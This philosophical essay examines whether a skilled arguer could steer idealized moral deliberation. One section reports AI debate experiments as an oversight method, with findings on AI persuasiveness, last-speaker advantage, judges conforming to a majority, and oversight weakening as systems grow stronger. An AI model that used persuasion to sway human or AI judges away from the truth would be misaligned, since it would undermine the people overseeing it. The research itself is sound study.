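A court lets a lawyer for each side try to persuade the jurors and hopes that the lawyers' skills cancel out, rather than looking for jurors whom no lawyer could influence. An ideal-deliberation theorist could likewise count only the verdicts Clara would reach after hearing an equally able advocate for every side. If the yacht dealer sent his arguer, for example, the clinic would send one just as good.

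### Equal chances to speak

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the best-known proposal of this kind. He holds that a moral norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the consequences of people generally observing it. Only the "unforced force of the better argument" may persuade them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four conditions he considers most important for such a discussion:

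- It leaves out nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal voice.
- People say what they honestly think, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nothing in the discussion coerces anyone.

Habermas first described these conditions as an *ideal speech situation*. He later found the term misleading because it suggests a state that real debates should measure up to, and he came to treat the conditions as assumptions people must make when they argue seriously. He also came to think that the world, rather than ideal agreement, makes empirical claims true. But he still defines moral rightness by ideal agreement, so his theory of morality is constitutive.

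A timekeeper with no moral views could enforce many of these conditions by checking that everyone had equal time to speak and that nobody made threats. Sincerity is harder to check, but whether a speaker believes what he says is still a psychological fact. These neutral rules restrain the arguer. He can't hide an argument that someone else in the room knows, and if he is only reading lines for the yacht dealer, the sincerity rule excludes him. Equal time could matter even more, since the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested did no better than coached debaters once the AIs had to write at human length and speed.

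However, "relevant" and "better" are evaluative words. If "the better argument" means whichever one wins under the neutral rules, the phrase adds nothing to those rules. If it means the one that ought to win, the theorist again needs a standard of good reasons, which risks making the account circular or trivial.

The word "could" brings back the problem of emptiness, because an arguer who could lead everyone to accept either of two rival norms would seem to make both valid. A newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Habermas reports a related objection by Christopher McMahon, that if only the group's joint judgment makes a norm valid, no participant has a reason to judge its validity from her own perspective.

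Giving every side equal time also requires deciding which sides to include. Suppose three advocates argue that Clara owes 0%, 5% and 10% of her income, and she takes the average, 5%. If the yacht dealer pays for two more advocates, who argue for 1% and 2%, the average falls to 3.6%, even though each position still has one advocate and equal time.

### Winning whatever the opponent does

An advocate can win a debate just because his opponent makes a mistake. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed *dialogue games* to explain logic, and these games offer a way to set such mistakes aside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains, a proponent states a thesis, an opponent challenges it, and the first player with no permitted move loses. If the proponent says "A and B", the opponent can choose either half and demand that he state it. If he says "if A, then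 B", she can state A, and he must then be able to state B. He may state a claim with no logical parts only if she has already stated it, so he can't win by introducing premises she might dispute.

Suppose the proponent's thesis is "Clara can afford to give, and if she can afford to give, then she can afford to give." If the opponent challenges the second half, she has to say that Clara can afford to give, and he wins by repeating her words. If she challenges the first half, he loses, because he would have to make the claim himself, which the rules forbid. A thesis is valid only if the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does, so this thesis is invalid.

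This suits a theorist worried about eloquence, because the rules alone determine which of the two players has a winning strategy, and one of them always does. But that doesn't mean every moral question has an answer, because the proponent can successfully defend only truths of logic. He can't defend "Clara ought to give", because he may not state it before the opponent does. He also loses if he defends "It's not the case that Clara ought to give", because the opponent states that she ought to, and the rules give him no reply.

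The theorist can get further by letting the opponent begin with concessions taken from Clara's start state. The proponent then has a winning strategy for any thesis that follows from those concessions in the game's logic. This resembles Schwartz and Velasco's strict definition of "ought" and has the same weakness. If Clara's concessions contradict each other, the proponent can win with any thesis.

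### Arguments that attack each other

*On the acceptability of arguments* (Dung, 1995) introduced a framework that handles conflict better. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A group of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A group is *acceptable* if none of its members attack each other and it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The *grounded* group is the smallest acceptable one. Dung showed that there is always exactly one grounded group, as *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (2017) notes. A *preferred* group is an acceptable one that isn't part of any larger acceptable group, and there may be several.

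Suppose Clara considers three arguments:

- **Give:** The patients need the money more than she does, so she ought to give it.
- **Keep:** She has done her share over twenty years, so she may keep it.
- **Theft:** Taking money from the clinic's safe would rob the patients, so she mustn't do it.

Give and Keep attack each other, and nothing attacks Theft, so every acceptable group must include Theft. Theft alone is acceptable, because it attacks neither of the other two and so defends neither. This is the grounded group. Theft and Give together are also acceptable, because Give defends itself by attacking Keep, its only attacker. The same is true of Theft and Keep. These two pairs are the preferred groups.

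| An argument stands if it is in | Theft | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grounded group | Yes | No | No |
| at least one preferred group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| every preferred group | Yes | No | No |

Grounded acceptance leaves open whether Clara ought to give the money, while preferred acceptance allows two conflicting answers. If a theorist counts an argument's conclusion as true whenever the argument belongs to at least one preferred group, then it is true both that Clara ought to give the money and that she may keep it.

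A third standard sometimes accepts more arguments than the grounded one. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) describes the *ideal* group as the largest one that defends all its members and is contained in every preferred group. Suppose Keep is instead the argument that no argument about how Clara spends her own money deserves attention. It attacks both Give and itself, so it can't belong to any acceptable group. Theft and Give then form the only preferred group, which is also the ideal one, while the grounded group still contains only Theft.

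These standards also differ in who has the burden of proof. According to Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, an argument belongs to the grounded group if and only if its defender can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. An argument belongs to a preferred group if its defender can avoid being trapped in a contradiction, which is much easier. A constitutive theorist would have to choose between these burdens, and her choice would determine whether Clara's question has no answer or two answers.

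Dung's framework also takes the attacks as given. If any objection counts as an attack, an able advocate can always find one. He might say that the clinic owes Clara something after twenty years of gifts, so taking money from the safe wouldn't be robbery. Theft and this new argument then attack each other, and the grounded group is empty. If only good objections count, someone has to decide which ones are good.

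### Equal skill and the last word

Equally skilled advocates don't guarantee a verdict either. Suppose two of them take turns arguing before the earlier deliberator, whose endorsement of tithing starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to 1 or 0 with each argument.

| Round | After the speech for | After the speech against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.334 |

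Her endorsement of tithing ends up alternating between 2/3 after a speech for it and 1/3 after a speech against it. If it is *a* after a speech against, the next speech for tithing raises it to (*a* + 1)/2, and the next speech against halves that to (*a* + 1)/4. Once the pattern is steady, this equals *a*, so *a* = 1/3. She reaches the same pattern wherever she starts, and she ends up favoring whichever side speaks last.

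The better the advocates are, the more her view depends on who spoke last. If each speech moves her 90% of the way to its target, she swings between about 0.91 and 0.09. Having both advocates speak at once would prevent either from having the last word, but if she then moves towards the midpoint of their two targets, she just approaches 0.5.

Now suppose she averages her starting value with the targets of all the speeches. After *n* speeches on each side, her endorsement is (start + *n*)/(1 + 2*n*). Ten speeches on each side move her from 0.6 to about 0.505, or from 0.4 to about 0.495. Equal numbers of speeches pull her towards 0.5 but never across it, so her starting value decides the verdict.

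A defender can reply that equally able lawyers may have unequal cases, and that cancelling out their skill should reveal which case is better. The halfway model can represent this. Suppose each speech for tithing moves her a share *s* of the way to 1, and each speech against moves her a share *t* of the way to 0. In the long run, she stays above 0.5 even right after an opposing speech if *s* is greater than *t*/(1 − *t*). If opposing speeches move her 10% of the way, supporting ones need to move her just over 11%. If opposing speeches move her 30%, supporting ones need about 43%, and at 50%, no supporting speech can keep her above 0.5.

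So opposed advocates can produce a verdict that doesn't depend on who speaks last, if one case moves Clara sufficiently more than the other. That is a gain for a constitutive theorist, but *s* and *t* describe how Clara responds, and an arguer who gives her the egoist novel before the debate can change both.

### Debates with known answers

Some experimental evidence suggests that debate may favour the truth. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken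 general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of human judges who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, didn't help.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by about 7 percentage points. Results for AI judges are mixed. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. More capable debaters may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew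 stronger.

Researchers can score debates this way only because they already know the right answers. On the constitutive reading, there is no right answer about tithing until ideal deliberation supplies one. If a debate moved sixty people from giving to keeping, nobody could count those changes as errors or corrections. The results are more useful on the tracking reading, but a realist would still have to show that moral truths are easier to defend than moral falsehoods, as seems to be the case with truths about aircraft.

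A constitutive theorist who judges debates by whether they reach verdicts that almost everyone accepts, such as that torture for amusement is wrong, assumes that ideal deliberation endorses those verdicts. The controlling arguer puts that assumption in doubt. Success on easy questions also wouldn't show that debate settles the disputed ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on questions without known answers, most of them moral dilemmas, so they measured who won rather than accuracy. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of AI models. The judge, also an AI model, chose the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of the debates about it, whichever models were arguing. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot, although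 one side may have had the better case. Each model was more persuasive when it defended the view it already favoured, so giving both sides a copy of the same model doesn't guarantee them equally able advocates.

Agreement among judges can't replace a known answer as a check on their verdict. In the 2026 experiments, researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, then had panels of three read a debate and discuss it. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 25% when it didn't. Discussions that required consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Because the researchers knew the answers, they could tell that the judges were conforming to the majority rather than yielding to the better argument. If a panel reached a consensus about tithing, a constitutive theorist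 would have no answer to check it against.

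## Accepting that some moral questions have no single answer

Suppose an arguer can still steer Clara after every repair to the account. Depending on which permitted route he takes, she concludes that she owes the clinic a tenth of her income, a hundredth, or nothing, but no route leads her to believe that she should rob it. A theorist with no repairs left could accept that the question of how much she owes has no single answer, and could do so in at least four ways.

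| Response | Does Clara owe a tenth? | What the arguer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | There is no definite answer | Persuade her of an answer that is neither true nor false |
| Pluralism | She could justifiably believe that she does or that she doesn't | Choose which justified answer she believes |
| Relativism | Yes at some endpoints, no at others | Choose which answer is true for her |
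| Active choice | Only if she commits herself to giving it | Influence what she commits herself to |

### Agreement about bricks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has long been drawn to idealizing subjectivism, asks how much it would matter if his possible idealized selves disagreed. He expects that few if any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Spending his life that way would then be a mistake for him, even if they never agreed on what else was worth doing. Groups of people can also agree on what to reject without agreeing on what is best, as when a committee that can't settle on a voting rule unanimously rejects one under which everyone loses badly.

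Tolerance leaves the constitutive account unchanged and gives up only the answers on which routes diverge. How much this matters depends on the question. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, calls a person's values *under-defined* if all the facts about her still don't determine a unique set of values as hers. He points out that this often makes no difference to what she should do. Clara doesn't need to know whether she owes 10% or 10.1%. But if the answer could be anything from nothing to 10%, she has no guidance on the question she asked.

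The remark about bricks is also less reassuring when an arguer, rather than chance, chooses the route. If one route in a million ends in eating bricks, Clara will almost certainly never take it by chance, but a capable arguer might look for it. Ignoring such rare routes would bring back the problem of how to weight them.

### Two kinds of fitness

Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness. Someone who wants to get fit may discover that marathon runners and sprinters are both very fit, but that nobody can have both bodies. She can train for marathons without thinking that sprinters are making a mistake, and neither she nor the sprinters have to accept that someone who never exercises is also fit. Gloor thinks that "doing good impartially" can likewise be made precise in several defensible ways. Freivogel similarly concluded from his simulations that more than one endpoint can be justified,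 but not every position can.

On a pluralist view, Clara can be sure that she ought to give a tenth while accepting that an equally careful person might settle on a hundredth. Gloor sees nothing unstable in this, because Clara is moved by the patients' need for medicine, and that need doesn't depend on whether it would move everyone else.

It is hard to say which positions are justified. Gamester treats fundamental disagreements between reasonable outlooks as indeterminate, and holds that one outlook is better than another by the lights of a third if this follows from the third outlook's standards for judging outlooks, together with the non-moral facts. Clara's standards favour sympathy before her conversion and detachment afterwards, so each of her outlooks may be better by its own lights. If an outlook only has to pass its own standards to be reasonable, then a coherent Caligula's outlook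 is reasonable, but requiring it to pass everyone's standards might leave no outlook reasonable.

Suppose the pluralist finds a standard that permits giving a tenth or a hundredth but rules out giving nothing. The arguer can then lead Clara only to answers she could have justifiably reached without him. That is much less power than deciding what is true, but it would probably still be enough for a yacht dealer, who could lead her to give only a hundredth.

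### Each endpoint true for those who reach it

Relativists offer definite answers again. They say it is true for Clara that she owes a tenth if she ends up believing so, and that she owes nothing if she ends up an egoist. They therefore openly accept capture. Some relativists will not mind, since Street already accepts that a coherent torturer would have reason to torture. But hardly anyone has defended the further claim that a third party can create moral truths for someone else by talking to her.

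Path dependence also makes relativism harder to state. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* distinguishes two ways reflection might go if no facts about what to value hold for everyone. In one, each person's reflection converges, so she can reasonably call the result her own morality. In the other, it diverges, and the result may depend on whether she had coffee first or on the order in which she met the arguments. A relativist who says that truth varies from person to person can answer Clara only in the first case. In the second, truth has to vary with where reflection ends, and Clara hasn't reached an endpoint yet. When she asks what she owes, the relativist can tell her only that whatever she comes to believe will be true for the person she becomes, which doesn't help her decide whether to meet the arguer. The relativist could appeal to her present attitudes instead, but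 would then face the problems of a standard fixed in January.

### Hypothetical selves as advisers

Carlsmith goes further than tolerance. He describes a trap for anyone who treats her idealized self as the authority on what to do. Suppose Clara believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She asks what to do, and the answer is whatever a fully informed Clara would do. But she is the fully informed Clara, and she is waiting to find out. At some point she has to decide without looking up the answer in a further version of herself. (Accounts based on desires escape this particular loop, since people can have desires without deciding to.)

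He therefore proposes treating hypothetical selves as advisers. One is a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can replay history with changes. He trusts this ghost a good deal, partly because it is no cleverer than he is. He then imagines letting it copy itself, invite other people, redesign its own mind, and eventually found a civilization of ghosts that reports back on what it values. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts. As they became stranger, he would trust them less, and he would increasingly have to decide, rather than discover, whether they had gone wrong by his standards. Gloor quotes him as saying that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless she chooses to let them.

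Gloor reaches much the same conclusion by asking what a person would have to decide before she could start reflecting. He imagines a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser and the means to run experiments on copies of oneself. Clara would have to decide whether to bring friends, whose values might sway her, or stay alone and risk being swayed by loneliness. She would also have to decide whether to enhance her mind, and whether she would still trust the result. With the outside world paused, no patients would be waiting for medicine, which might make her less likely to build her life around helping them. She would have to make all these judgment calls with the outlook she already has. Gloor asks why, if she is competent to do that, she isn't competent to form a conviction about the patients now.

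On this approach, the fact that an arguer could turn Clara into an egoist is just one more fact about her. When a friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. Clara can do the same. The arguer's merely hypothetical success doesn't commit her to anything, whereas on the constitutive account his arguments could settle what she owed even if she never met him, provided that her ideal deliberation would include them.

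But an arguer who does meet her can influence her choice of advisers. Suppose Clara can consult three of her possible selves. One has spent another twenty years supporting the clinic, one has studied the economics of aid, and one has lived for herself. The arguer points out, truthfully, that the first has known no other life, that the second has stopped thinking about individual patients, and that only the third has seriously tried both giving and not giving. He never recommends egoism, but Clara respects experience, so she grants the third self authority, and the third self advises her to stop giving. If Clara adopts a rule for choosing advisers, he can influence her choice of rule in the same way.

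If the arguer misled Clara about what the third self had experienced, or if she cares about the patients more than she respects experience, she may have made a mistake by her own standards. But if nothing she already values settles whom to trust, her choice creates a standard instead of conforming to one, and Carlsmith suggests that such a choice is in a sense "infallible". A choice the arguer shaped would then be as infallible as any other. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such choices differ from arbitrary ones. He expects that they at least don't leave the chooser indifferent, but Clara isn't indifferent after her conversion either.

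A defender can fairly reply that a person's choice is still her own when someone influences it, and that she can refuse to talk to the arguer. But active choice was supposed to ensure that no arguer's success binds her, and it does this only if he never actually persuades her. It also abandons the original account, because what ideal deliberation would endorse no longer makes anything true.

### What there is to lose by reflecting

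Clara might choose to trust reflection completely, and there is a familiar argument for doing so. If every good way of reflecting leads to the same answer, she misses that answer by clinging to her present views. If different ways lead to different answers, no answer is better than the others, so she loses nothing by reflecting.

Gloor rejects the second half of this argument for people who already have *convictions*, meaning opinions they guard against change. Clara cares about the patients. If reflection would lead her to one of many endpoints, none more correct than her present view, she would give up something she cares about and gain nothing.

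Let *p* be the chance that reflection converges on an answer better than Clara's own, *G* what she gains by deferring to it if so, and *L* what she loses if reflection changes her conviction without converging on a better answer. Deferring is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. For someone with no convictions, *L* is zero, and any chance of convergence is enough. Gloor argues that losing a conviction in this way would be just as bad as missing the true morality, if there is one. Then *L* equals *G*, and Clara should defer only if *p* is above one half. If she would keep her conviction in half the cases where reflection doesn't converge, the threshold falls to one third. A controlling arguer lowers *p* and makes her more likely to lose her conviction, which strengthens the case for protecting it.

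History supports the opposing case. Moral attitudes have changed enormously, and intelligent, apparently decent people, many with firm convictions, have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. Gloor accepts that anyone with an incomplete grasp of the moral options should keep an open mind and expect discoveries that could change how she thinks. The calculation also relies on Clara's conviction without testing it, so a slave owner who ran it with his own convictions would have found an equally good reason not to listen to abolitionists.

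Gloor recommends a middle course. Clara could guard her concern for the patients while keeping an open mind about how much it requires of her. Gloor lists other dangers of open-minded reflection, including attackers who simulate a person's reflection to influence its outcome and arguments that persuade by exploiting quirks of the human mind.

### The realist's explanation

Moral realists can take all this as evidence for their view. It seems obvious that someone could be argued, through steps she welcomed one at a time, into a false moral view that she would never give up. This is easy to understand if moral truth is independent of what anyone would endorse, because the argument could then change what she endorses without changing what is true. None of the four responses explains it as simply. Ridge notes that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon, two prominent defenders of independent moral truths,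 both endorsed versions of Egan's objection that quasi-realists can't make sense of their own fundamental errors.

Ridge replies on behalf of quasi-realism that the objection depends on conflating what *would* change a person's mind with what *could*. On his account, saying that something "might" be so is roughly saying that any acceptable standard of evidence would permit believing it. Clara can be certain that no improvement would in fact make her give up a belief, and still think that her evidence permits the opposite belief. This explains how she can coherently doubt herself. The reply is not enough for a constitutive theorist, who must also say what would make the belief false.

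On Milo's account, as on the realist's, an arguer can mislead Clara without changing what is right. Realists therefore overstate their case if they claim that only independent truth can explain how someone is argued into error. They do have an advantage when the arguer can steer the deliberation that is supposed to make moral claims true.

That advantage may not help Clara find out what she owes. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, considers realists who think that moral facts are not part of the natural world and cause nothing. He rejects Street's claim that evolution has probably made most of our moral beliefs false, because an equally strict standard would undermine our trust in our eyesight. But evolution would have selected for unjust favouritism towards relatives and against a passion for global justice, and our ancestors held many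 moral beliefs that we now think wrong. He concludes by induction that our own starting beliefs are a mixture of truth and error.

Realists usually answer that reflection can sort the true from the false. Hayward objects that reflection selects for beliefs that fit together, and nothing shows that independent moral truths do. Suppose it is true both that Clara must keep the clinic open and that she must save for her daughter, but she can't afford both. If she reflects and wants a tidy outlook, she will drop or weaken one of these two true principles because they conflict in practice, and so move away from the truth. Hayward suggests that if people still feel that such tidying improves their moral views, they may not be seeking independent truth.

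So a realist can say that the arguer has led Clara into error, or out of it, but Clara may be unable to tell which, because both outlooks are coherent and she finds each convincing while she holds it. This doesn't refute realism, since facts can hold even when no one can discover them, as facts about the distant past do when every trace has vanished. Hayward also leaves open whether his argument applies to realists who identify moral facts with natural ones. Such facts could affect what people believe, as Lonnie's dehydration can affect what a doctor recommends.

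### Staying undecided

Dai thinks nobody should be confident in any of these positions. His six alternatives range from facts about what every intelligent being should value to no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational, and he finds all six plausible. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he explains why by recalling a cryptography internship. A confident colleague had invented a method for generating random numbers, and Dai, a beginner, quickly broke it. Cryptographers learn from such experiences to distrust their own ideas, but philosophers rarely can, because someone whose theory has an absurd consequence can always accept the consequence. Dai adds that people confidently hold incompatible positions and have explored very few of the possible arguments. If he is right, the failure of every repair so far is fairly weak evidence that no repair exists, and the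 survival of a moral verdict so far is equally weak evidence that no arguer could overturn it.

He doesn't object to proposing new theories, only to risking a lot on one. His main example is the design of powerful AI. An AI built to follow human values would have the wrong goal if independent moral truths conflicted with those values, while one built to look for independent moral truths could be disastrous if there were none. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he recommends keeping options open by gathering generally useful resources and avoiding possible moral catastrophes until people understand morality better.

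For Clara, this is a reason to avoid what she can't undo. If she stops giving, the clinic closes and some patients die, and no later discovery will reverse that. If she gives for another year, she loses a tenth of that year's income but can still stop afterwards. The advice is weaker than it looks, because she can't recover the money she gives either, and to count a patient's death as a worse loss than a boat, she has to rely on her current values, which the arguer may already have started to change.
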